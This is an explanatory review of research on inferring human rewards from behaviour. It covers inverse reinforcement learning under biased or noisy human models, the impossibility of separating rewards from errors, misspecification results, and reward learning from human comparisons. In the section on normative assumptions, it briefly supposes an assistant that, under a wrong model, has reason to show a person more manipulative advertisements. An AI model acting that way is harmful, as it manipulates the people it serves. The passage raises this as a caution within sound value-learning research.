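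The model that Google Maps tested fixed one horizon for all drivers. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let it change from moment to moment, since people may plan less under pressure. Their method, SC-AIRL, extends adversarial IRL in two stages. It first learns one reward together with several policies, each of which adds up that reward over a different number of steps and relies on a learned estimate for what follows. It then freezes the policies and fits weights p(h|s) that say how much each one contributes in a given state:

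π(a|s) = Σ_h p(h|s) π_h(a|s)

The data came from two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot within 30 seconds, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the participant's in traffic situations that were not in the training data.

| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
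| One planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the state (SC-AIRL) | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the planning depth vary with the state clearly helped, but it accounts for only part of the gain over standard adversarial IRL. In the crossing task, a single fixed depth achieved more than half of that gain. The fixed-depth gain isn't due only to shorter planning, because the new models also leave out the potential-shaping term. Plain imitation did better than all the models with a reward, as one might expect when the test resembles the training data so closely.

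SC-AIRL made better predictions than the standard method, but the two learned similar rewards. Their rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving, only slightly below the correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87 between two training runs of SC-AIRL itself. The design makes a large difference less likely, because SC-AIRL learns the reward while giving all depths equal weight and estimates each person's depth only afterwards, so what it learns about people's foresight can't correct the reward.

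It is also unclear whether the estimated depth measures foresight. Kim and colleagues compared it with questionnaires and found that more anxious participants varied their depth less (a correlation of −0.30, p = 0.033), but the relation weakened after adjusting for task scores (p = 0.108). More impulsive drivers planned further ahead when close to another car. This correlation was fairly strong after the same adjustment (0.42, p = 0.003), but the underlying measure agreed poorly between training runs. More impulsive pedestrians, if anything, planned less far ahead near traffic. As a better test, Kim and colleagues propose putting the same person under time pressure to see whether her estimated depth falls.

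### Drivers who overlook the ice

Someone may plan well and still leave things out of the plan. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who first picks a set C of objects to attend to, then drives as if nothing else were there. She picks the set with probability

P(C|s) ∝ exp[V(s,π_C) − |C| + Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(s,C)]

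V(s,π_C) is how well she would actually do if she planned with only those objects in mind, and |C| is the number of objects, which stands for mental effort. The last term represents her habits of attention. For example, if φ counts the patches of ice in the set, a negative λ means that she tends to overlook ice.

In a small grid world, a driver earns 100 for reaching her goal and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty, but a car on it slips sideways 40% of the time. In one layout, a driver with full attention avoids both patches of ice. With λ = −10 for ice, she drives over the first patch but avoids the second, where a slip could send her into a parked car. With λ = −100, she drives over both.

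An analyst who assumes full attention might conclude that a driver who tends to overlook ice likes driving on it. Banerjee and colleagues tested how well that explanation fits 100 simulated trips by such a driver. They gave standard IRL the true rewards and let it add a bonus for ice and adjust the noise and discount factor. The best-fitting policy was noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver used two icy gaps between cones about equally often, while the fitted policy used the first and largely avoided the second.

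This failure depends on which rewards the analyst allows. A reward of log π would still fit how often the driver took each action in each state, but it would not show why she chose those actions, and it would predict her behaviour badly if someone told her about the ice.

Rearranging the same kinds of object helps reveal what a driver overlooks. In tests on 1,000 simulated drivers in 25 layouts, the method recovered biases about ice and cones well, but not those about parked cars. The penalty for overlooking a parked car is so large that the V term outweighs the bias, so drivers with quite different biases behave alike. In a more realistic simulator, with ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the method needed about 12 minutes of driving to recover three other biases.

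All of these drivers were simulated, and the analyst knew their rewards. Inferring rewards and attention together would be harder, since a driver who passes close to a cone may not have noticed it or may not mind hitting it. The model is also awkward as a description of people, because the driver decides what to ignore using V(s,π_C), which takes the ignored objects into account.

### Habits and learners

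Some people repeat the same error for no obvious reason. Laidlaw and Dragan proposed in 2022 to model such errors by applying the softmax rule to whole policies instead of single actions. In their model, the error comes from the person's choice of policy, so she repeats it as she follows that policy.

This changes how much the analyst should learn from repetition. Suppose a woman takes the lift on ten mornings in a row, and the analyst wonders whether she prefers the lift by 1σ or the stairs by 1σ. If every morning is a fresh choice, the record favours a preference for the lift by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. If she picked one habit at the start, by a softmax rule based on its average daily reward, the ten mornings amount to a single choice, and the odds are only 2.7 to 1. The habit model also predicts the eleventh morning better. Under this model, she will almost certainly take the lift, even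 if the stairs would suit her more.

Other people do correct their mistakes with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before finding out that she likes thrillers. All the models so far would treat her early choices as evidence of her taste. The paper studies what an observer can infer about her taste when the observer sees only her choices, but she also sees how much she enjoys each film.

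It considers two kinds of learner. The first has no regret in the long run, which means that her total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option,

Σₜ [max_a r(a) − r(aₜ)],

grows more slowly than the number of choices. An observer can do nearly as well as she does by always recommending whatever she chose last. But nobody can count on learning the sizes of her rewards. If thrillers are worth 1 to her, she may end up watching nothing else whether comedies are worth 0.9 or 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of inference, there is some learner of this kind for whom the error in the estimated rewards never dies out.

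The second kind of learner follows the softmax rule, using her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true ones over time. She never stops making small mistakes, and how often she makes them shows how much the options differ. An observer who knows σ and the sum of the rewards can estimate the rewards just by applying the softmax formula to her overall choice frequencies. Suppose thrillers are better than comedies by 1σ, but she picks between them at random for the first 20 evenings. The estimated difference is 0.78σ after 100 evenings and 0.98σ after 1,000.

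These theorems are about idealised learners, and the paper's guarantees depend on the learner eventually finding out what is good for her. The new employee who never notices the stairs doesn't find out, because he has no reason to try them and so his estimate of them never improves. He loses the same amount every morning he takes the lift, so his regret grows in proportion to the number of mornings.

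## From 2017: separating what people want from how they err

An analyst who models temptation or inattention has already decided which kind of error to look for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an analyst who assumes no particular kind of error and must infer both what a person wants and how she errs. They proved that this analyst cannot rule out any reward function from the person's behaviour, even knowing exactly what she would do in every situation.

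### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair, (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all her foresight, biases and habits. The pair explains her behaviour if p(R) equals the policy π the analyst observes. The softmax rule combined with the soft Bellman equation is one planner, and naive hyperbolic discounting is another. The usual methods fix the planner, or pick it from a short list, and then solve for R.

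Suppose a woman takes the stairs every morning although the lift is waiting. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for stairs | Reward for lift | She takes | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Stairs | Stairs |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Stairs | Lift |
| Indifferent: takes the stairs whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Stairs | No difference |

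The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so it would explain her behaviour just as well if the lift were worth 100 to her. This is enough to prove that any reward fits any behaviour.

Inconsistent choices don't separate what she wants from how she errs. If she takes the stairs on 73% of mornings, the softmax rule with σ = 1 implies that the stairs are better than the lift by 1. A reversed softmax rule, with probabilities proportional to exp(−Q/σ), implies that the lift is better by 1. If she takes the stairs that often out of habit, her choices imply nothing about the value of either.

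Observing someone in two sufficiently different environments usually determines the reward up to a constant when the planner is known, but more environments may not help when the planner is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −p, which treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(−R) = p(R). The two minus signs cancel in every building the woman might work in, so an anti-rational woman with reversed rewards always acts the same way as a rational woman with the original rewards.

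Suppose an assistant is meant to help her, and one option is better than the other by 1, but it can't tell which. If it always picks the stairs, it may lose 1 every morning. If it tosses a coin, it loses 0.5 on average whichever option is better, and no rule guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues (2017). For any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

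### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

The anti-rational woman sounds far-fetched, and scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has two steps:

1. Any pair that explains the behaviour also produces the policy, with one short extra instruction to apply p to R. The shortest program for the policy therefore can't be much longer than the shortest program for any such pair.
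2. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One combines the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. A third reverses both signs of the second.

The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.

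A preference for short programs favours a good account of the woman's behaviour, but it doesn't determine which part of the program to call the reward. A program containing her real goals and errors may well be much shorter than a list of everything she does. In that case, the shortest program for her policy would also contain those goals and errors, and the indifferent planner could run that program internally while its official reward stays at zero.

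"Slightly longer" means longer by at most a constant, c, that depends on the programming language. The formal result applies to languages in which the extra instructions add no more than c. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has a program one symbol long and all its rivals have very long ones. Even a modest constant can matter, because a simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but it doesn't prove that the right pair is further from it.

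Armstrong and Mindermann offer that last claim as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. A full account of someone's errors has to state how large each one is. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers have influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error, and the same person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. Choosing one particular way to separate reward from error would then require information that isn't in the behaviour.

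The argument about the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture. "Take the highest" and "take the lowest" are about equally long instructions, so if the right pair has a short program in some language, its opposite usually does too.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs remain competitive when the measure also counts computing time. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward's, fails because each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the other trick in the rest.

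### Normative assumptions

People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions and argue that an analyst has to supply some, because they cannot be derived from observed behaviour.

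Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands. Her call makes sense under two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and judge Bob's hand by the odds, or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and judge his hand by his confidence.

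An analyst might be able to tell what Alice wants by examining her brain. One version of her estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. But the analyst would have to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would also help, if the analyst assumes that she is trying to get what she wants.

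The choice of assumption matters most when an assistant can influence the person. Suppose a manipulative advertisement makes someone buy a product. Under one pair, she is rational and likes the product, while under another, her reward is unchanged and the advertisement overrode her judgement. Both predict the purchase, but an assistant that accepts the first has a reason to show her more such advertisements.

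### Learning the errors from data

An analyst might still learn most of the planner from data with weak enough assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An analyst whose model allows only random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

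They first assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because the reversed pair satisfies it too. So they also assume either that she is close to optimal or that the analyst knows her rewards in some tasks.

The test used simulated demonstrators in random 14 × 14 grid worlds with seven rewarded squares. The six kinds of demonstrator were an optimal one, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one with a short planning horizon, one overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one underconfident about this. Each came in a consistent version and one with softmax noise. The learned planner was a neural network whose layers imitate repeated substitution in the Bellman equation.

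When the rewards were known for 7,000 tasks, the network learned the planner from those tasks and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Without known rewards, the network was first trained to imitate an optimal planner, and the algorithm then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The score is the share of the maximum true reward that an agent earns by planning perfectly for the inferred reward. The table averages the published results over the six demonstrators of each type.

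| Method | Consistent demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice | 95.8% | 48.1% |
| Learned planner, arbitrary starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% |

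Learning the planner was safer than assuming a wrong one when both used the same kind of network. But the network only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Learning did better with noisy demonstrators, where the exact planner earned only about half as much as the learned one. An exact planner that allowed for noise would have been a stronger comparison.

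The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without a starting point near optimal, the algorithm found almost worthless rewards, but it predicted what demonstrators would do after the walls had moved better than any other method. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, while the two successful learning methods predicted 62% and 64%. Accurate predictions, even in new mazes, are therefore no evidence that a method has separated rewards from errors.

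The simulated demonstrators kept the same bias in every maze, as the first assumption requires. Real people may not, because they use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Someone who is overconfident about deadlines may be cautious when driving.

### Which wrong models still give usable rewards

If the analyst can't learn the planner, she has to assume one, and it will be wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes are harmless when data are unlimited. Their looser standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

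| Assumed model | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Softmax around noise-free values | Any pattern of errors in which the best action is the most frequent | A wrong noise scale only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

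Suppose a commuter takes the best of three routes 50% of the time, the worst 30% and the middle one 20%. Fitting a softmax model to these choices identifies the best route but ranks the other two in the wrong order. This error does no harm while the best route is open, but if it closes, an assistant that always recommends the top-ranked available route will recommend the worse of the remaining two.

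The condition in the second row tolerates a fair amount of random error, but many systematic errors violate it. The most frequent action is the wrong one for a smoker who wishes to quit but usually smokes, and for an employee who takes the lift because they have never noticed the stairs.

A wrong noise scale is harmless by both standards because it only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the reward function can take any form, almost no sensible model is robust, by either standard, to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

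### Small mistakes, large errors

That result counts any change in the ranking, however slight, as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how wrong the inferred reward can be. Its distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small mistake in γ or the transition probabilities makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

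The two-state machine shows how this can happen. Its owner has a γ of 0.9, but suppose the analyst assumes 0.89. Under that assumption, one reward function that fits her choices perfectly gives 299.8 for keeping a good machine, 31.4 for replacing a good one, −0.5 for keeping a worn one and −267.9 for replacing a worn one. An assistant that plans for these rewards with the correct γ will replace the machine every month. Under the true rewards, this gives the owner a total of −20, while never replacing the machine gives −9.

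Potential shaping causes the problem. Large shaping terms cancel exactly at a γ of 0.89, but at 0.9 a hundredth of each term remains, and the terms are in the hundreds. An analyst who assumes that replacing the machine costs the same in either state excludes such rewards. Her small error in γ then leads her to infer a replacement cost of 1.99 instead of 2. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards may avoid their negative results, provided that the true reward satisfies the restriction.

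They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a reward that ranks policies in nearly the opposite order. This applies to any model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward, including the softmax rule. For example, a woman who takes the stairs 50.1% of the time and one who takes them 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, but a tiny error in the records can make one look like the other. The distance counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores the size of a preference. The mistake matters little if both women are almost indifferent, but it is serious if they care a lot and choose very erratically.

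Even with the correct reward and planner, an analyst who doesn't know a person's beliefs may be unable to predict their choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for AI systems that choose optimally given their own model of the world. In the paper's example, a medical system has learned exactly how each of two treatments affects patients, but must then treat people whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Two models of the disease fit everything an observer has seen, but they make different treatments optimal for the new patients. The observer therefore can't rule out either treatment, though in other cases it is sometimes possible to rule out a choice.

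### When better models guarantee better rewards

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether improving a model of human choice reliably improves the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. They measured the reward's error by the squared distance between its inferred and true parameters, θ.

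Hong and colleagues first prove that a nearly correct model of a person can still lead to a very wrong estimate of her reward. When actions are continuous, like steering angles, then for any assumed model and any set of records, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose true θ is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half the largest value the candidate rewards allow. The proof constructs a person who, under her true reward, is unusually likely to take exactly the recorded actions. A spike in probability at a single steering angle can be so narrow that it hardly changes the overall distribution. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, since her bias would have to match the particular records the analyst happened to collect.

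Their second theorem gives a guarantee:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL divergence between the person and the model]

θ̃ is the inferred parameter vector and θ* is the true one. The left side is averaged over data sets, and the right side over the states the person visits. The theorem requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strictly concave in θ, with curvature at least c. If this holds, halving the model's error halves the bound on the reward's squared error.

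The bound's usefulness depends on c. For a softmax choice between two options, where θ is the difference in reward and σ = 1, the curvature is the product of the two choice probabilities. If the difference is at most 1, the factor 2/c is about 10. If it can be as large as 5, the factor is about 300, because the person makes so few mistakes that one more or one fewer per thousand choices changes the estimate considerably.

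Concavity also rules out some plausible people. Roughly, it requires that once a rising reward makes an action less attractive, raising the reward further doesn't make the action more attractive again. Beth, the sophisticated walker who avoids donut shops, can violate this. Suppose the only donut shop is on the direct route to the café, and vary the immediate pleasure of a donut, which was 10. Below 7, she takes the direct route because she can resist the donuts. Between 7 and 13, she takes the detour. Above 13, she takes the direct route again, this time for the donuts. Her first step along the direct route is therefore compatible with either a weak or a strong taste for them.

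Hong and colleagues report that, with natural biases, small errors in the model of human behavior mostly did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They tested simulated biases and one derived from real people's play, using grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft.

Skalse and Abate object to the theorem's measure of error because doubling every reward changes θ a lot but changes no decision, while reversing the sign of very small rewards hardly changes θ but reverses every decision. They also note the theorem's assumption that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true without restrictions on the reward. The machine example suggests that the two papers mostly describe different situations. With a restriction that determines the reward, a small mistake in γ changed the replacement cost by 0.01, but without one, the same mistake could produce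 almost any reward. An analyst therefore has good reason to improve her model of human choice only if she also has reliable knowledge that limits the possible rewards.

### What mistakes can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an analyst can sometimes infer a person's reward better from irrational behaviour than from optimal behaviour, provided the analyst knows what kind of irrationality the person has.

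Alice, the naive walker who ends up eating donuts, shows why. If a patient, rational person with her tastes walks to the café, the analyst learns only that the café is worth more to her than a donut's total of 4. Alice's walk also sets an upper limit, so with k = 1 the café must be worth between 10.4 and 28 to her.

The benefit disappears if the analyst uses the wrong kind of model. Chan and colleagues found that assuming softmax choice for people with other irrationalities made the inferred rewards far worse in randomly generated MDPs. The same happened in a driving environment, for example when the driver was short-sighted.

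An analyst who assumed the right kind of irrationality could often infer preferences correctly, even with the wrong parameters. If the analyst assumes that Alice's k is 0.5 instead of 1, the limits on the value of the café become 9 and 15. The true value of 16 lies just outside them, but the analyst still correctly infers that Alice prefers the café to the donuts. An analyst using the softmax rule would probably infer the opposite.

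### Choosing the noise scale

Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong noise scale is harmless when data are unlimited and rewards can take any size. But an assistant may have only a few observations and a fixed set of candidate rewards, and then the noise scale matters.

Suppose the analyst initially considers it equally likely that the woman prefers the stairs by 1 and that she prefers the lift by 1. In fact she prefers the stairs, with σ = 1. Over three mornings, there is an 18% chance that she takes the lift more often than the stairs. If she takes the lift on two of the three mornings, an analyst who uses the correct σ puts the odds that she prefers it at 2.7 to 1. One who assumes a σ of 0.25, and so overestimates her rationality, puts them at 55 to 1. One who assumes a σ of 4 is still almost undecided, at 1.3 to 1, and will easily revise this view as more data arrive.

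*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) gives a general argument for this asymmetry. If a person never errs, her true reward is among the best-fitting rewards, whatever σ the analyst assumes. If she errs, the probability that the model gives to the mistaken choice under her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed 1/σ rises. An analyst who overestimates her rationality therefore becomes confident in conclusions drawn from her mistakes.

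They propose measuring σ first, by giving a person a known reward to pursue, such as a score for each colour of square in a grid world, and choosing the σ that best explains what she does. In their simulations, they used four such rewards with five responses each, then inferred an unknown reward from five further responses. When the simulated people were very noisy, measuring σ first gave much better results than using the common default of σ = 1, and nearly the same results as using the true σ.

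Calibration also helped when people had systematic biases, both in simulations and in a study with real participants. But if someone's most frequent choice is a mistake, a larger σ makes the analyst less sure of the wrong conclusion without reversing it. The method also assumes that people are as careful with an assigned goal as with their own.

The right σ can differ between kinds of evidence, because showing a robot what to do may be harder than judging which of two attempts is better. Ghosal and colleagues found that, even with the same σ for both, demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people choose fairly well and less informative when they choose badly.

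Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the asymmetry with a newer method that infers a probability distribution over rewards. They simulated experts at four levels of rationality, from nearly random to nearly optimal, and analysed each expert's choices using all four values of 1/σ. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action compared with the expert. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when the assumed rationality was lower than the expert's actual rationality. With more demonstrations, using the correct value mattered more, but slight underestimation still seemed safer than overestimation.

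These experts all followed the softmax rule in grid worlds, so the result supports a rule of thumb only for random errors. Underestimating rationality can also cause mistakes when the size of a preference matters. With plenty of data, an analyst who assumes twice the true σ will infer rewards twice as large. If she then compares the woman's preference for the stairs with the known cost of repairing them, she may pay for repairs that aren't worth it to the woman.

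## From 2017: learning rewards from human comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this ability to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips. They showed people pairs of short clips of the robot, asked which was better, inferred a reward function from the answers, and trained the robot to maximise it. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and AI companies have since used it to train chatbots.

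In RLHF, the person judges behaviour instead of acting, so the analyst needs to model how the person compares behaviours rather than how they plan.

### From comparisons to rewards

Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the rewards r(s,a) over the two clips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that

P(she prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It is also the softmax rule from the background section with two options and σ = 1. The analyst looks for the reward function, here a neural network, that makes the recorded answers most probable. Fitting it requires no Bellman equation, because the formula contains only rewards within the clips. Planning is needed later, when the robot learns to maximise the inferred reward.

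Christiano and colleagues modified the softmax rule by assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. The chance that a judge picks a clip whose total reward is 5 lower is then 5.6%, compared with 0.7% under the plain softmax rule.

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and judges took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks with known rewards, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, results with 5,500 comparisons were mixed. The method matched or beat training on the true score in some games, but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

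The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons as the agent improved, because clips from early training contain little evidence about the rewards of skilled play. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on endlessly.

Comparisons can reveal something that choices cannot, because the two clips may start in different states. The owner of the two-state machine chooses only between keeping and replacing the machine she has. A judge can also compare a month of keeping a good machine with a month of keeping a worn one. If the judge considers only that month's rewards, she prefers the good machine 73% of the time, which shows that the reward for running a worn one is lower by 1. With enough comparisons, the analyst can find all four rewards up to a single constant, whereas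 choices leave one unknown number per state.

### Scoring a whole answer

For a chatbot, the state is usually the conversation so far and the action is a complete answer. The judge compares two answers to the same prompt, so each "clip" contains a single action and the discount factor γ doesn't affect the comparison. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt doesn't affect it either. This ambiguity is harmless because the chatbot only chooses between answers to the prompt it has received.

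A conversation with several turns is harder to fit into this scheme. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that training a chatbot to maximise the score of each answer separately amounts to setting γ to 0. Suppose a user describes a chest pain and the chatbot asks how long it has lasted. The question tells the user nothing, and its benefit comes only with the next answer. A chatbot trained with γ = 0 will ask the question only if the question's score already includes that later benefit.

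### Demonstrations and comparisons as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of evidence. In both, a person picks an option c from a set C, with probability

P(c) = exp(r(c)/σ) / Σ exp(r(c′)/σ)

where the sum covers every option c′ in C, and r(c) is the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for. In a comparison, C contains the two clips on the screen. In a demonstration, it contains everything the person could have shown.

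Suppose the driver has three routes, with 0, 1 and 2 left turns, and an analyst wants to know whether she likes or dislikes each turn by 1, with σ = 1. If she demonstrates the route without turns, the odds are 7.4 to 1 that she dislikes them. If she instead prefers it in a comparison with the one-turn route, the odds are 2.7 to 1. A comparison with the two-turn route would have been as informative as the demonstration, but the analyst would have to think to ask about that pair. In their experiments, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative at first and comparisons were more informative later, for fine-tuning.

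The same formula applies to other behaviour once the analyst decides what options the person had. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen "stop here" over whatever the robot was about to do. Someone who says "Do not go into the water" could have told the robot to stay still but didn't, so she presumably wants it to go somewhere.

Jeon and colleagues warn that the analyst can easily get the option set wrong when nobody has written it down. The new employee who has never noticed the stairs, for example, is choosing from a set that contains only the lift. Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations here, because showing him both options and asking which he prefers avoids this mistake.

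### Rewards within the clip, or good decisions

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that judges add up the rewards within each clip, a sum known as the partial return. Christiano and colleagues asked their judges to do something like this, telling them, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The judges still seem to have considered what would happen after the clip. In the racing game Enduro, they tended to favour any progress towards overtaking a car, even before it earned a point. This helped the agent, which did better than a comparable one trained on the true score.

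Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that judges respond to regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If each action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

V* is the value of a state to someone who follows the best plan from there. The bracket is the highest total reward still achievable after the clip, and regret is how much the clip has lowered that total. The judge is more likely to prefer the clip with less regret, again by the softmax rule.

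Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination. It gets a reward of −1 for each move, 1 for each coin it picks up, and 50 for arriving. In one clip, it drives two moves away from the destination and collects a coin on each. In the other, it drives two moves towards the destination.

| | Away, with two coins | Towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −2 |
| V* at the start | 44 | 44 |
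| V* at the end | 42 | 46 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, by partial return | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 12% | 88% |

The starting state also matters if the clips begin in different places. Knox and colleagues describe two clips. In one, a car speeds towards a wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because partial return includes the scrape but not the coming crash.

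When outcomes are uncertain, Knox and colleagues define regret so that it doesn't depend on luck. The regret of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), where Q* is the value of taking the action and following the best plan afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins. The negative of regret, Q* − V*, is the action's advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others.

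### What the comparisons identify

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, even if the analyst doesn't know γ. Comparisons by partial return can fail to do so in three situations:

- **Judges who never err.** Suppose a bet wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and declining it pays 0. A consistent judge ranks winning above declining and declining above losing, and would do the same if the win were only 9. But the bet is worth taking at 11 and not at 9.
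- **Tasks that can end early.** Adding 2 to every reward changes no comparison between clips of equal length. But it turns a cost of 1 per move into a gain of 1, and the van will then avoid its destination to keep driving.
- **Clips with a single action.** These comparisons don't depend on γ, so they can't reveal it, although γ can change which policy is best.

Analysts can work around these failures. Because real judges err, analysts can infer how large a win is from how often judges prefer it to declining. Christiano's team gave all its tasks a fixed length, and economists routinely assume a value for the discount factor γ.

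The theorem also doesn't guarantee recovery of the true reward, because comparisons by regret depend only on advantages, which potential shaping leaves unchanged. For the two-state machine, the best plan is never to replace it, so keeping has an advantage of 0 in either state. Replacing has an advantage of −1.1 for a good machine and −0.1 for a worn one. These are the same values that the analyst with the wrong anchor inferred as rewards earlier. A judge who rates decisions therefore can't reveal that a worn machine costs anything to run, while one who rates only the month's rewards can. Regret makes it easier to find the best policy in the present environment, but partial return can reveal more about the rewards themselves.

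### How people judged

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery task on a 10 × 10 grid. The workers learned the rewards as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves before comparing clips of three moves each. After removing those who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

The regret model gave people's answers a probability of about 57% on a geometric average, compared with 54% for the partial return model and 50% for guessing. Neither model predicted individual answers well. Still, among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

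The researchers then inferred rewards from the comparisons and computed the best policy for each inferred reward. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often than the partial return model. The researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the partial return model, and without those clips it led to worse driving than random moves.

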